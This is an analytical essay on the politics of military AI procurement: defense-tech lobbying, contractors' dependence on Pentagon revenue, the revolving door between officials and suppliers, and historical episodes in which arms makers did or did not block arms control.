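For its size, Palantir lobbies about 30 times as much as Lockheed Martin. Some of that lobbying has nothing to do with weapons, because Palantir also sells to immigration authorities and other civilian agencies. A company that expects to grow will also spend more on politics than its current sales would justify. Since 2020, Palantir's lobbying has doubled and Anduril's has tripled, while Lockheed's and RTX's have fallen slightly.

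The companies give to both parties. Brian Schimpf, one of Anduril's founders, donated $7,000 to Adam Smith, the leading Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, according to Military Times' *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (2026). A donation this small doesn't buy much influence, but it may help a company's executives get a meeting.

Many of these firms' requests concern how the Pentagon buys. In 2023, Palantir's Shyam Sankar told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with other transaction agreements, and an industry group called the Software in Defense Coalition sent senators a similar message. Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promoted the agreements in 2025. These requests are good evidence that a constituency exists, but they don't show that it opposes arms control. Easier buying rules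 also help new firms take work from older ones. When the budget is fixed, drone makers compete with makers of crewed fighters for the same money, so their lobbying may partly cancel out.

### Which firms depend on the military?

A supplier that could not survive without the Pentagon would probably fight much harder for its contracts than one that could easily do without them. Companies rarely publish their exact military income, but contract records and ceilings put rough limits on it.

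| Firm | Known military business | Total annual revenue | Rough dependence on military sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | $912 million from the Pentagon in fiscal year 2025 | Not public | Very high |
| Palantir | $903 million from the Pentagon in fiscal year 2025 | About $4.5 billion in 2025 | About 20 percent |
| Microsoft | Part of a $9 billion cloud contract, plus other sales | Over $250 billion | Probably a few percent at most |
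| Google | Part of the same cloud contract, plus AI work | Over $250 billion | Probably a few percent at most |
| OpenAI | Contract worth up to $200 million, plus classified work | Over $10 billion | Probably a few percent at most |
| Anthropic | Contract worth up to $200 million before its blacklisting | Over $10 billion | Under 2 percent even before the blacklisting |

Anduril depends on the military most, because nearly everything it sells is for armed forces or border agencies. Palantir's 20 percent figure excludes sales to allied militaries and any work missing from the public records. Governments of all kinds provide about half of its revenue, so losing their trust would hurt it badly. Still, it now has a large commercial business, so it could survive without the Pentagon more easily than Anduril could.

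Microsoft and Google could lose all their military work and remain among the largest companies in the world. Even if one of them had received the full $9 billion from the cloud contract in a single year, its revenue would have risen by less than 4 percent. Four companies share that contract, and by March 2026 the Pentagon had awarded only about $1 billion under it. Microsoft also suffered no visible harm from losing the Army's headset program.

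A $200 million contract is small for OpenAI and Anthropic, even if they receive the full amount in one year. This helps explain how Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026. The supply-chain designation was a bigger threat because it also affected what Anthropic could sell to military contractors.

Firms that can do without military work may still choose it. Google left Project Maven in 2018 but has since returned to military work. Large companies may value Pentagon contracts for reasons other than revenue, such as good relations with a government that also regulates them. But they are unlikely to lobby for an arms race to protect 2 percent of their sales, especially if a conflict with China would threaten the rest.

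### Factories, data centers and investors

Anduril has begun to build the kind of local support that older contractors have. The California company has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced plans for more in Ohio and Rhode Island. Toh and Ayoub suggest that it may be copying the big contractors, which spread production across many congressional districts. Cheaper land and labor could also explain some of these choices. If the planned factories open, members of Congress from five states would have Anduril jobs to defend. Some of those jobs could be in places that already rely on the military. Thorpe's *Appendix 6.2. Economically reliant districts* includes one Mississippi district, which had 13 defense facilities in 2005 and 2006.

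Software creates far fewer jobs than shipbuilding for the same money. In 2024, Palantir had about 4,000 employees and $2.9 billion in revenue, or over $700,000 per employee. Huntington Ingalls, the largest US military shipbuilder, had about 44,000 employees and $11.5 billion in revenue, or roughly $260,000 per employee. That is nearly three times as many jobs per dollar, even before counting suppliers. Shipyard workers also live near the yard, whereas programmers can work in big cities where no single employer matters much. By Thorpe's argument, military software should create weaker local constituencies than ships do.

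AI needs a lot of computing power, but the data centers that supply it give members of Congress little reason to fight for military AI. Once construction ends, a data center employs few people for its cost. Most data centers also serve mainly civilian customers and would stay open if the Pentagon cancelled its AI programs.

Investors are a more likely replacement for factory workers as a political constituency. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, using figures from the Silicon Valley Defense Group, reports that private investment in the top 100 privately held defense firms rose from $230 million in 2016 to $86 billion in 2025. These investors' influence comes from money and from access to officials who have worked in the industry. Their votes matter little because they are not concentrated in any one district.

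One example of how such money can be used is Leading the Future, a super PAC that AI investors and companies created in August 2025 to oppose candidates who are "looking to slow down AI deployment". Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Marc Andreessen, an early investor in Anduril, Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of Palantir, and Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI. They modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against two Democrats who favored stricter regulation and lost their races in 2024.

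Leading the Future targets AI regulation in general, not limits on weapons. Most of its backers would probably still want fewer rules for AI if the Pentagon bought no AI, so procurement did not create this constituency. The group could still affect arms control by helping to defeat politicians who want to regulate both civilian and military AI. Showing that it had done so would require an election in which the group intervened because of a candidate's position on military AI.

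### Opposition from AI workers

Employees who object to military work are also a constituency in the AI industry, though they are much less common at traditional arms makers. They have some power because good AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. The 2018 protests at Google changed the company's policy but did not stop Project Maven.

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. OpenAI said its technology would not be used for either purpose. Both companies then signed agreements for classified work that spring.

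The Google employees who signed the letter were well under 1 percent of the company's workforce. In 2025, Google had also dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons, so the signatories could no longer appeal to it, as protesters could after 2018. The Pentagon now has several approved suppliers, so workers would have to persuade most of them at once, which the letter tried to do by asking the companies to "stand together".

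Some OpenAI employees have turned to elections instead, backing a political action committee called Guardrails Alliance that campaigns for stronger AI regulation. They and Brockman are therefore funding opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Like Leading the Future, Guardrails Alliance focuses mainly on AI regulation in general, so it could win many elections without changing what the Pentagon buys.

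## What happens when people move between the Pentagon and its suppliers?

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the firms that government buys from or oversees. Research on the Pentagon suggests that companies gain from these moves but has not shown that the moves raise total weapons spending. For AI, there is so far a list of people with conflicts of interest, but very little evidence of what they changed.

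### Favors, toughness or knowledge

The best-known scandal involved Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official who agreed to an inflated price for leasing refueling tankers from Boeing and then took a job there. She pleaded guilty to a felony and was sentenced to nine months. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) uses the case to illustrate the theory that officials do favors for companies that later hire them.

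Two other theories are less sinister. Officials who want a job in industry might be unusually strict, because strictness shows employers their skill. A contracting officer who is good at finding padding in bids would also be good at preparing bids that pass inspection. Or companies might hire former officials for what they know, such as how the rules work and whom to call.

| Theory | While the official is in government | After the official joins the company |
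|---|---|---|
| Favors | The future employer gets easier treatment or more contracts | Further gains are possible but not necessary |
| Showing skill | Officials who later leave are stricter than their colleagues | The company gains from an able employee |
| Buying knowledge | The future employer gets no special treatment | The company does better while the knowledge is fresh |

All three could be true of different people, or even of the same person at different times.

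### How many officials move

GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) counted 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials working in 2019 for 14 large contractors, none of which was an AI firm. About 94 percent had been acquisition officials, such as program managers and contracting officers, and only 102 had been generals, admirals or senior civilians. Weapons makers employed nearly all of them. Raytheon employed 315, while the five companies that mainly sold commercial products employed at most 88 combined.

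GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) found 2,435 such people at 52 contractors in 2006. The totals cannot show a trend because the second count covered far fewer companies. But Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics appear in both counts, and the number of such people at the three companies combined rose by about a fifth, from 688 to 829. Some of that increase may have come from companies they bought between the two counts.

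GAO estimated that at least 422 of the 2,435 people in the earlier count could have been working on contracts of their former agency, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen. It was not looking for violations and noted that each case might have a proper justification. The contractors' data included only 1,263 of the 2,435 people, so a regulator who relied on company records would miss almost half.

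The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) counted a more powerful group. Its *New Report Exposes Path of Top Pentagon Officials to Pentagon Contractors* found that the top 20 contractors had hired at least 645 former senior officials, military officers, members of Congress and senior congressional staff by 2018. Nearly 90 percent of them worked as lobbyists. These counts measure how many people have an opportunity to do or return favors, not how many take it.

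### What companies gain

Emery and Faccio compared the contracts firms won from a government agency before and after hiring someone who had worked there. Their study covered 12,869 firms and 187 agencies from 2000 to 2018, so the results are not specific to defense, though the Department of Defense was the largest source of recruits. In the year after hiring someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, a firm was about 82 percent more likely to win a contract from that agency. The average chance in the sample was under 3 percent, so this is a rise of roughly 2 percentage points.

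Firms had no such gain when the recruit had left government more than two years earlier. That fits the knowledge theory, since contacts and information lose value over time. Firms were also 75 percent more likely to win a contract in the year *before* the hire. This may reflect favors from officials to their future employers, but a firm might also hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won. Emery and Faccio could not link the earlier gains to the most powerful officials, who would have been best able to do favors.

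Even if companies hire these people only for their knowledge, taxpayers can lose money. After such a hire, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract, and the price increases were 24 percent larger. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, which should need fewer changes, so some of the knowledge may be about how to get more money out of the agency.

The best study of the Pentagon alone, Luechinger and Moser's *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2012), looks mainly at people moving from companies into government. It examines how share prices changed when presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama chose people with company ties for senior Pentagon posts. Across 85 cases, the company's shares rose on the day by an average of 0.82 percent more than the wider market would predict. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $82 million. Shares also rose by 0.79 percent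 when companies hired former officials, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong, but these investors had reasons for theirs. James Roche, a former Northrop Grumman executive, was secretary of the Air Force and had the final say when it chose the maker of the F-35. He chose Lockheed's team, in which Northrop was a main partner. This doesn't show that Roche favored his former employer, since Lockheed's team may have had the better aircraft.

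*The value of the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014), the published version of the study, adds that political connections increased the volume of companies' government contracts and finds no effect on close competitors' share prices. The second finding matters for the arms race argument because, if investors had expected an appointee to buy more of a whole class of weapons, competitors' share prices should have risen too. The gains look more like an advantage over rivals than an increase in total spending. However, investors might have expected competitors to get a smaller share of a bigger market, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

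Other results are mixed. *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors* (Wang, 2014) found that excess profits were smaller at defense contractors with politically connected boards, the opposite of what one would expect from corruption. Luechinger and Moser also cite work by Fisman and colleagues, who found that news about Vice President Dick Cheney's health had no significant effect on companies connected to him. Outside defense, *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door* (Koch, Luechinger and Moser, 2024) found that companies' shares rose when their executives joined the first Trump cabinet or Biden's. But *Does the revolving door swing both ways?* (Houston and Ferris, 2015) found long-term gains only for firms that hired former politicians, not for those whose managers entered politics. Investors may therefore overestimate how much a company gains when its executives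 join the government.

### Evidence from patents and securities law

None of these studies can measure an official's individual decisions. Patent data make this possible, because one examiner decides each application and the patent office assigns applications almost at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, used over a million applications to study examiners who later joined law firms that file patents for clients. These examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firm that later hired them, and 6.2 to 11 percent more to other firms in the same ZIP code, where they might have hoped to work.

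The extra patents seem to have been worse, since other patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often. Examiners were also more lenient in years when firms were hiring. This pattern is hard to explain by knowledge alone, and it requires no explicit deal, since an examiner may just avoid annoying a possible employer.

Evidence on securities lawyers suggests the opposite. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) found that law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, tend to hire its harsher prosecutors. A reputation for toughness helped these lawyers get jobs. But the finding is about prosecutors' overall harshness, so a prosecutor could still have been lenient with a particular firm.

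Emery and Faccio report that Kempf (2020) found both effects among credit analysts at the ratings agency Moody's. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, but leniency toward a particular bank raised an analyst's chance of getting a job there. The same could happen at the Pentagon, where a program manager might be strict with every contractor except the one she wants to join.

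Patent examiners have more freedom than most Pentagon officials. Supervisors approve most of the examiners' decisions with little scrutiny, whereas a major weapon must get past several reviews and Congress. The patent results probably overstate how much one official could help a fighter jet maker. They may be a better guide to small software prototype deals, which fewer people check.

### AI executives and investors in government

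Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission could shape laws and budgets, though it could not award contracts. By Toh and Ayoub's count, Congress enacted more than 100 of the commission's recommendations in 2021. Schmidt pushed for more spending to speed up military use of AI, and critics objected that he was simultaneously investing in AI startups through his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors.

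The commission clearly affected policy, but nobody has shown that Schmidt's investments affected the commission. Both parties supported the laws, and a chair with no investments might have given the same advice. Schmidt also helped develop the Pentagon's AI ethics principles in 2019, which suggests he was not interested only in sales, although such principles can make a product easier to sell.

Michael Obadal can affect purchases more directly. He was a senior director at Anduril until he joined the government. In September 2025 the Senate confirmed him as under secretary of the Army, a job in which he oversees business operations and acquisition strategy. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to recuse himself from most matters that affect the company's financial interests.

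These promises would keep him out of a contest between Anduril and another drone maker. They would help less if the Army were deciding how many drones to buy from all suppliers, or how much testing drones need. Someone who has spent years at a company that makes autonomous weapons may sincerely believe that the Army needs more of them, and selling the stock will not change that. The same problem arose before AI, when Gerald Cann, who had run undersea warfare at General Dynamics, joined the Navy and had to choose among three anti-submarine weapons, one of which he had developed.

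There is no public evidence that Obadal has helped Anduril. Any such help would be hard to detect in sales figures, because the company's Pentagon revenue had already grown from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in fiscal year 2025, which ended the month the Senate confirmed him.

In mid-2025 the Army also made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a special Reserve unit: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew of Thinking Machines Lab. They advise on AI strategy and on how soldiers could use the technology. The Army says they have no part in its contracts with companies, but Toh and Ayoub point out that the executives' advice could still increase demand for their companies' products.

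The Army signed its $10 billion agreement with Palantir that same summer. Nothing public suggests that Sankar's commission influenced the agreement, and officials could not have arranged such a large merger of contracts quickly.

The Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders, gained 15 members in the summer of 2026. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the defense technology investor Blake Masters and Palantir's Theo Wold. The new members could influence which threats and technologies the Pentagon takes most seriously, but they do not choose suppliers. It is too early to say whether their advice has changed anything. Andreessen already had another kind of influence because he had advised the second Trump administration on candidates for defense and intelligence posts.

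Full-time officials matter more than any of these advisers. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary who made Maven a program of record and signed the "Funding Palantir" memo, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. His orders show how much one such official can do for a supplier. Proving a conflict of interest would require evidence that his old firm, or someone he owed a favor, gained from the orders.

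### What the rules cover

The main US restrictions apply to people leaving government. This is how they stood when GAO reviewed them in 2021:

| What the rule forbids | Who it applies to | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Taking pay from a contractor | Officials with certain roles or decisions involving that contractor and more than $10 million | 1 year |
| Contacting the former agency to influence it | Senior officials | 1 year |
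| Lobbying the executive branch on Pentagon matters | Generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank | 1 or 2 years, depending on rank |
| Representing a company on a matter that was under the official's responsibility | All former officials | 2 years |
| Representing a company on a matter the official worked on substantially | All former officials | For life |

The lifetime ban still allows a former official to help a company with the contract she used to run, provided she has no direct contact with the agency and shares no confidential information. For example, she can write the arguments that a colleague presents to the agency. The lobbying rule also forbids such behind-the-scenes help, but only for the most senior people, who made up about 6 percent of GAO's 2021 count.

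The one-year ban on pay covers work for the contractor as an employee, officer, director or consultant. It would probably also miss a former official who joined a venture capital fund that owned part of the contractor, unless the contractor was really paying her through the fund. This gap mattered little when the main suppliers were large public companies, but most new AI suppliers depend on venture capital funds.

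Cooling-off periods also do little about part-time advisers, who can keep their business careers while they advise. A separate law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars federal employees, including many part-time advisers, from taking part in "particular matters" that affect their own finances. But an agency can waive it for a member of an advisory committee if the need for that person's help outweighs the potential conflict of interest. Broad advice, such as a recommendation to spend more on AI, often isn't a "particular matter," so the law doesn't cover it.

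Enforcement is uncertain. GAO found only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff in a decade, but the department's inspector general did not track how many allegations it received. In 2017, a manager working on the Pentagon's planned JEDI cloud contract made false statements about his negotiations for a job at Amazon, a likely bidder. The inspector general referred him to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

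### Why the Pentagon hires from industry

The main defense of these moves is that the government lacks people who understand AI. Companies built the leading models, so most people who know how the models work and fail have worked for a supplier. If the Pentagon refused to hire or consult them, it would have to rely more on what salespeople told it. GAO also accepts that when contractors hire former officials, both sides benefit from better communication.

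Strict rules could also make the shortage worse. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that cooling-off periods may discourage talented people from joining the government, and they add that the hope of a better job later may make officials work harder. They do not think their results justify such periods. A young engineer who could earn several times as much at an AI company may accept a few years of government pay only if she can go back afterward.

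This is a good argument for hiring engineers who sell their shares and work for the government full time, but a weaker one for using advisers who keep their jobs or investments, because the Pentagon could get much of the same knowledge from people who had given theirs up. It would, however, get fewer famous people, and some of the best candidates would refuse.

AI also changes the effect of a cooling-off period. The companies in Emery and Faccio's study gained only from recruits with recent government experience, and knowledge of AI goes out of date faster than knowledge of submarines. A one-year wait would therefore make departing officials much less useful to AI suppliers, but if it also applied to engineers joining the Pentagon, much of the knowledge it needs from them would be out of date when they arrived.

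## Have arms makers blocked arms control before?

Arms makers have often worked against arms control, but they have rarely decided whether it succeeded. The best American example of a treaty that industry helped to stop is a 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, which a branch of the Army also opposed. Arms makers' profits have usually mattered less than either the armed forces' attachment to a weapon or the difficulty of checking that a rival is keeping its promises.

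### One industry at three conferences

American shipbuilders stood to lose work from three naval conferences between the world wars. Two succeeded and one failed, so the companies' interests alone cannot explain the results.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit battleships and aircraft carriers. The U.S. Senate later counted 30 American ships, worth about $300 million, that the country scrapped under the treaty. Eleven of them were battleships and battle cruisers still under construction. Fanning (1994), in *Peace And Disarmament*, a history of naval arms control, gives a shared desire to save money as a principal reason for the conference. The navy took the largest share of Japan's budget, and American businesses supported limits partly because they hoped for lower taxes. The shipyards still finished two battle cruisers as aircraft carriers,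 and the treaty did not limit how many cruisers a country could build.

In the summer of 1927, the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to close that gap. A few months earlier, the US Navy had given cruiser work to Bethlehem, Newport News and New York Shipbuilding. The Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), from a Senate inquiry led by Gerald Nye, valued the work at stake in the conference at $53.7 million. The work was very profitable, and New York Shipbuilding made 36.9 percent on a single cruiser.

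The three companies secretly paid a publicist, William Shearer, to go to Geneva. He spent six weeks there, using statistics to keep the British and American positions apart, according to Time's *Lobbyist Shearer*. *Big Navies*, a 1929 wire story, reports testimony that the companies paid him about $46,750 in all, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the value of the contracts. Bethlehem Steel told President Hoover that, as far as its leaders could recall, they had not known Shearer existed until that December.

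The conference failed, and Shearer took credit. In 1929 he sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay, saying he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the conference, according to Time's *Arson*. *Naval Propagandist* reported that weeks later he told a Senate committee he did not claim to have broken it up. He had reason to exaggerate his success when suing for his fee and to play it down when under investigation, so neither statement is strong evidence of his influence.

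Fanning has better evidence. A State Department inquiry found that Shearer had little influence on the American delegates and their technical advisers, and the shipbuilders' own records suggested that they had got little for their money. The department had some reason to clear its own delegates, but the dispute over cruisers is enough to explain the failure without Shearer. The Americans wanted parity with Britain and preferred heavy cruisers, while the British wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them light, to guard their trade routes. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* also gives this dispute as the immediate cause of the failure.

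At a conference in London in 1930, the same three countries did agree to limit cruisers. American shipbuilders still had cruiser orders to protect, but new leaders had taken office in Washington and London, and the two governments had chosen civilians instead of naval officers to handle the negotiations. The Shearer scandal may also have helped. Hoover encouraged the Senate to investigate because he thought the case might make a "useful public example", and Fanning writes that the scandal turned many editors and members of Congress against the arms builders.

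The shipbuilders profited from the failure at Geneva, even if they did not cause it. The Navy responded by asking for 71 new ships. Peace groups flooded Congress with letters and telegrams, and the Navy cut its request to 16, which Congress approved in 1929. One congressman said he would have voted against new ships if the conference had succeeded.

### The Nye Committee's evidence

The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and found that some companies had actively opposed almost all such proposals. Its best examples concern export rules.

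Before an international conference on the arms trade in 1925, manufacturers took their objections to a meeting at the Department of Commerce. The American delegation then helped weaken the draft agreement, and du Pont's representatives concluded that the final version would not hamper arms makers "materially". In 1933 Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut blocked an arms embargo that the Senate had already passed without opposition, and the industry thanked him. But even here the companies had a powerful ally in the War Department, which also opposed the embargo.

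The committee's evidence on naval treaties is weaker. It admitted that its record of what companies did about the 1922 conference was incomplete, and it relied heavily on Shearer's own claims about Geneva. The Senate had asked it to investigate the arms industry, so it read company files much more closely than those of foreign governments, whose demands may have mattered more.

It also found signs that the Navy used the shipbuilders to lobby for its own interests. Shearer testified that he had received secret Navy information and that an American admiral, William Pratt, had urged him to go to Geneva. Pratt later supported the London treaty, so either Shearer's testimony was unreliable or Pratt did not simply want more ships. If the Navy was using the companies, its own wishes would have been a problem for arms control even if the government had owned every shipyard.

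Many of the biggest military suppliers in the 1930s, including General Electric, General Motors and du Pont, sold mostly to civilians. Du Pont nevertheless fought several arms control proposals, partly because some threatened its civilian business. Around the time of the Washington conference, American chemical companies opposed controls on their industry and argued that national defense required high tariffs on foreign chemicals. A du Pont agent used an assumed name to write some of the news stories claiming that France and Britain were building huge poison-gas factories.

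### How the chemical industry changed sides

In 1925 the United States signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The American Chemical Society, veterans' groups and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service campaigned against it, and in 1926 the treaty's supporters in the Senate gave up without a vote. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. Industry probably helped block the treaty, but how much is hard to judge, because the Chemical Warfare Service was defending its own existence and did a lot to organize the campaign.

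Seventy years later the industry supported a much stricter treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1993, bans making and owning chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into civilian factories. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, helped design the inspections, and some of its members let officials practice them at their plants. In return, companies got rules protecting their trade secrets.

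By then American companies had almost no chemical weapons business to lose, since the government had stopped making the weapons. In 1990 two companies, Occidental and Mobay, had even refused to sell the Army an ingredient it needed for nerve-gas shells. But companies stood to lose a lot of exports if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that its members could lose as much as $600 million a year. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, despite determined opposition from conservatives.

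The companies' support probably helped, since it answered the objection that inspections would ruin American business. But the military had largely lost interest in these weapons, and in 1985 Congress had ordered most of the old stockpile destroyed. The ban also gave work to contractors, who earned tens of billions of dollars destroying the stockpile and finished in 2023.

Drug companies reacted differently in 2001, when negotiators proposed inspections for the treaty against biological weapons. American drug makers sold no such weapons, but they worried that inspectors would expose valuable research. The Bush administration rejected the proposal, saying that inspections would put commercial secrets and biodefense at risk and were unlikely to catch violators. Companies with civilian revenue can therefore support or oppose a limit, depending on how it affects that revenue.

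### Weapons laboratories and the price of a treaty

The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, chiefly Los Alamos and Livermore, belong to the government and have never depended on sales, but a ban on nuclear tests threatened their budgets and much of their work. In 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence of Livermore told President Eisenhower that more tests would make it possible to build "clean" bombs with little fallout. Eisenhower still suspended testing the following year.

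The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both superpowers their first real push toward nuclear arms control, according to the American Foreign Service Association's short history, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. President Kennedy wanted a permanent ban on all nuclear tests, but the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory.

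Teller testified against this treaty as well, and so did Livermore's director. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, supported it on four conditions, known as safeguards:

- an active program of underground tests;
- well-funded weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere;
- better ways to detect foreign tests.

Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new warheads, and it gave the laboratories a political promise of steady work.

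Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, later claimed that he and Livermore's director had turned President Carter against a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1978. They may have influenced Carter, but the Joint Chiefs also had objections, and Carter was more eager to finish SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear forces. Like Shearer, Agnew may have exaggerated his part.

Carter also tried to win support for SALT II with new weapons. In June 1979, shortly before he signed the treaty, he approved full development of the MX, a large missile with ten warheads. This did not satisfy the military. Biddle's *Silo Busters* quotes General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying that the country had to do far more to strengthen its nuclear forces "with or without SALT". After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty.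 The Senate never held the vote, but the Air Force still got 50 MX missiles.

Congress halted nuclear tests in 1992 over the weapons laboratories' objections. The Clinton administration then gave the laboratories a large and lasting program to maintain old warheads using supercomputers and experiments, including some with lasers, and their directors conditionally accepted a complete test ban. The Senate still rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Most Republicans doubted that the United States could detect small foreign tests or keep its own warheads reliable without testing.

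President Obama made the biggest of these bargains in 2010, to win approval of New START. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. In return for Republican votes, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that make and maintain warheads, and over $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, though Jon Kyl, the Republican who had negotiated for the money, voted against it. The Senate also required Obama to certify that he intended to modernize or replace all three types of delivery system and to maintain the American rocket-motor industry.

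New START expired in February 2026, but the programs continue, including Sentinel. Critics of lobbying tend to overlook this route to program lock-in because supporters of arms control agreed to it. It is unclear how much difference the promise to replace the aging missiles and submarines made, since a later president might well have replaced them without a treaty.

### Multiple warheads

The United States could have given up MIRVs, its multiple-warhead missiles, before the Soviet Union had any. Boeing and Lockheed, which made the missiles, had large contracts to lose, but Greenwood (1975), in *Making the MIRV*, did not find that contractors had pushed the program through. He traced it to several factors that reinforced one another. Engineers had a promising technology, the Air Force wanted to hit more targets, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to get past Soviet missile defenses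 without buying more missiles. Because so many people wanted the program for different reasons, few inside the government opposed it.

The timing also made a ban harder. The United States first tested missiles with MIRVs in flight in August 1968, 15 months before the first strategic arms talks, SALT I, began, and put them into service in 1970, while the talks were under way. That year the United States offered to ban testing and deployment, which would have preserved its lead, but demanded inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment without inspections but wanted to allow testing, which would have let its engineers catch up. Critics have long suspected that the United States demanded inspections because it expected Moscow to refuse.

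SALT I did not limit MIRVs. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, the agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based long-range missiles and the United States only 1,054 because of America's technological advantage, including MIRVs. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers often pursue several aims at once in arms control, including an advantage over the rival, citing the Nixon administration's treaty on missile defenses, which was also part of SALT I. That motive would also explain the lack of limits on MIRVs. The American lead did not last, and by the late 1970s U.S. officials feared that Soviet MIRVs could destroy U.S. missiles in the ground, which became the main argument for the MX missile.

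### The problem of inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer the main alternative to the theory that arms makers block arms control. They note that two rivals could keep the same balance of power and save a lot of money if both bought fewer weapons. They argue that such deals are rare because monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating often also reveals enough to help the other side win a war.

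Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose a country has promised not to build a weapon but could start a secret program for $2 billion, with a 10 percent chance of success within a year. Success would be worth $120 billion more to it than having the deal collapse, so the program is worth $10 billion on average (10 percent of $120 billion, minus the $2 billion cost). Keeping the deal is worth $20 billion more than a collapse. The country loses that $20 billion if the program succeeds, because its rival then sees the weapon, or if the rival catches the program before then. To offset the program's $10 billion value, the chance of losing the $20 billion must be at least 50 percent. Success accounts for 10 percentage points of that. The other 40 must come from the 90 percent of cases in which the program doesn't succeed, so the rival must be able to catch an unfinished program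 about 44 percent of the time.

The two countries need no inspectors if spies and satellites can catch 60 percent of such programs, but they do if the figure is only 20 percent. Inspectors may also see where the inspected country's defenses are weak, and its rival might then gain more from attacking or building up its own weapons than from keeping the deal. If no level of inspection is both strict enough for one side and safe enough for the other, there will be no deal, even if nobody makes money from weapons.

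This theory explains a lot about the period between the wars. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could count battleships well enough. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because a country could call up trained men and turn civilian aircraft factories to military production. Limits on them would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The theory also fits the Cold War. Negotiations to freeze the number of missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites had become good enough to count launchers.

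The case that best supports Coe and Vaynman is the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. These missiles were already in service, on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials eventually realized they could not accept such inspections themselves. The two sides later agreed on narrower ones. At one Soviet factory, which also made a permitted missile, the Americans used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the permitted one's design. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

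General Dynamics and Martin Marietta, which made the American missiles, lost orders under the treaty, but neither is known for fighting it. General Dynamics could keep selling a version of its cruise missile for ships and submarines, which the treaty did not cover.

Coe and Vaynman do not deny that domestic politics can obstruct a treaty, but they argue that this happens because inspections are usually too weak to convince hawks that the other side will comply. Their three sets of cases, including the failed inspections in Iraq before 2003, cover arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

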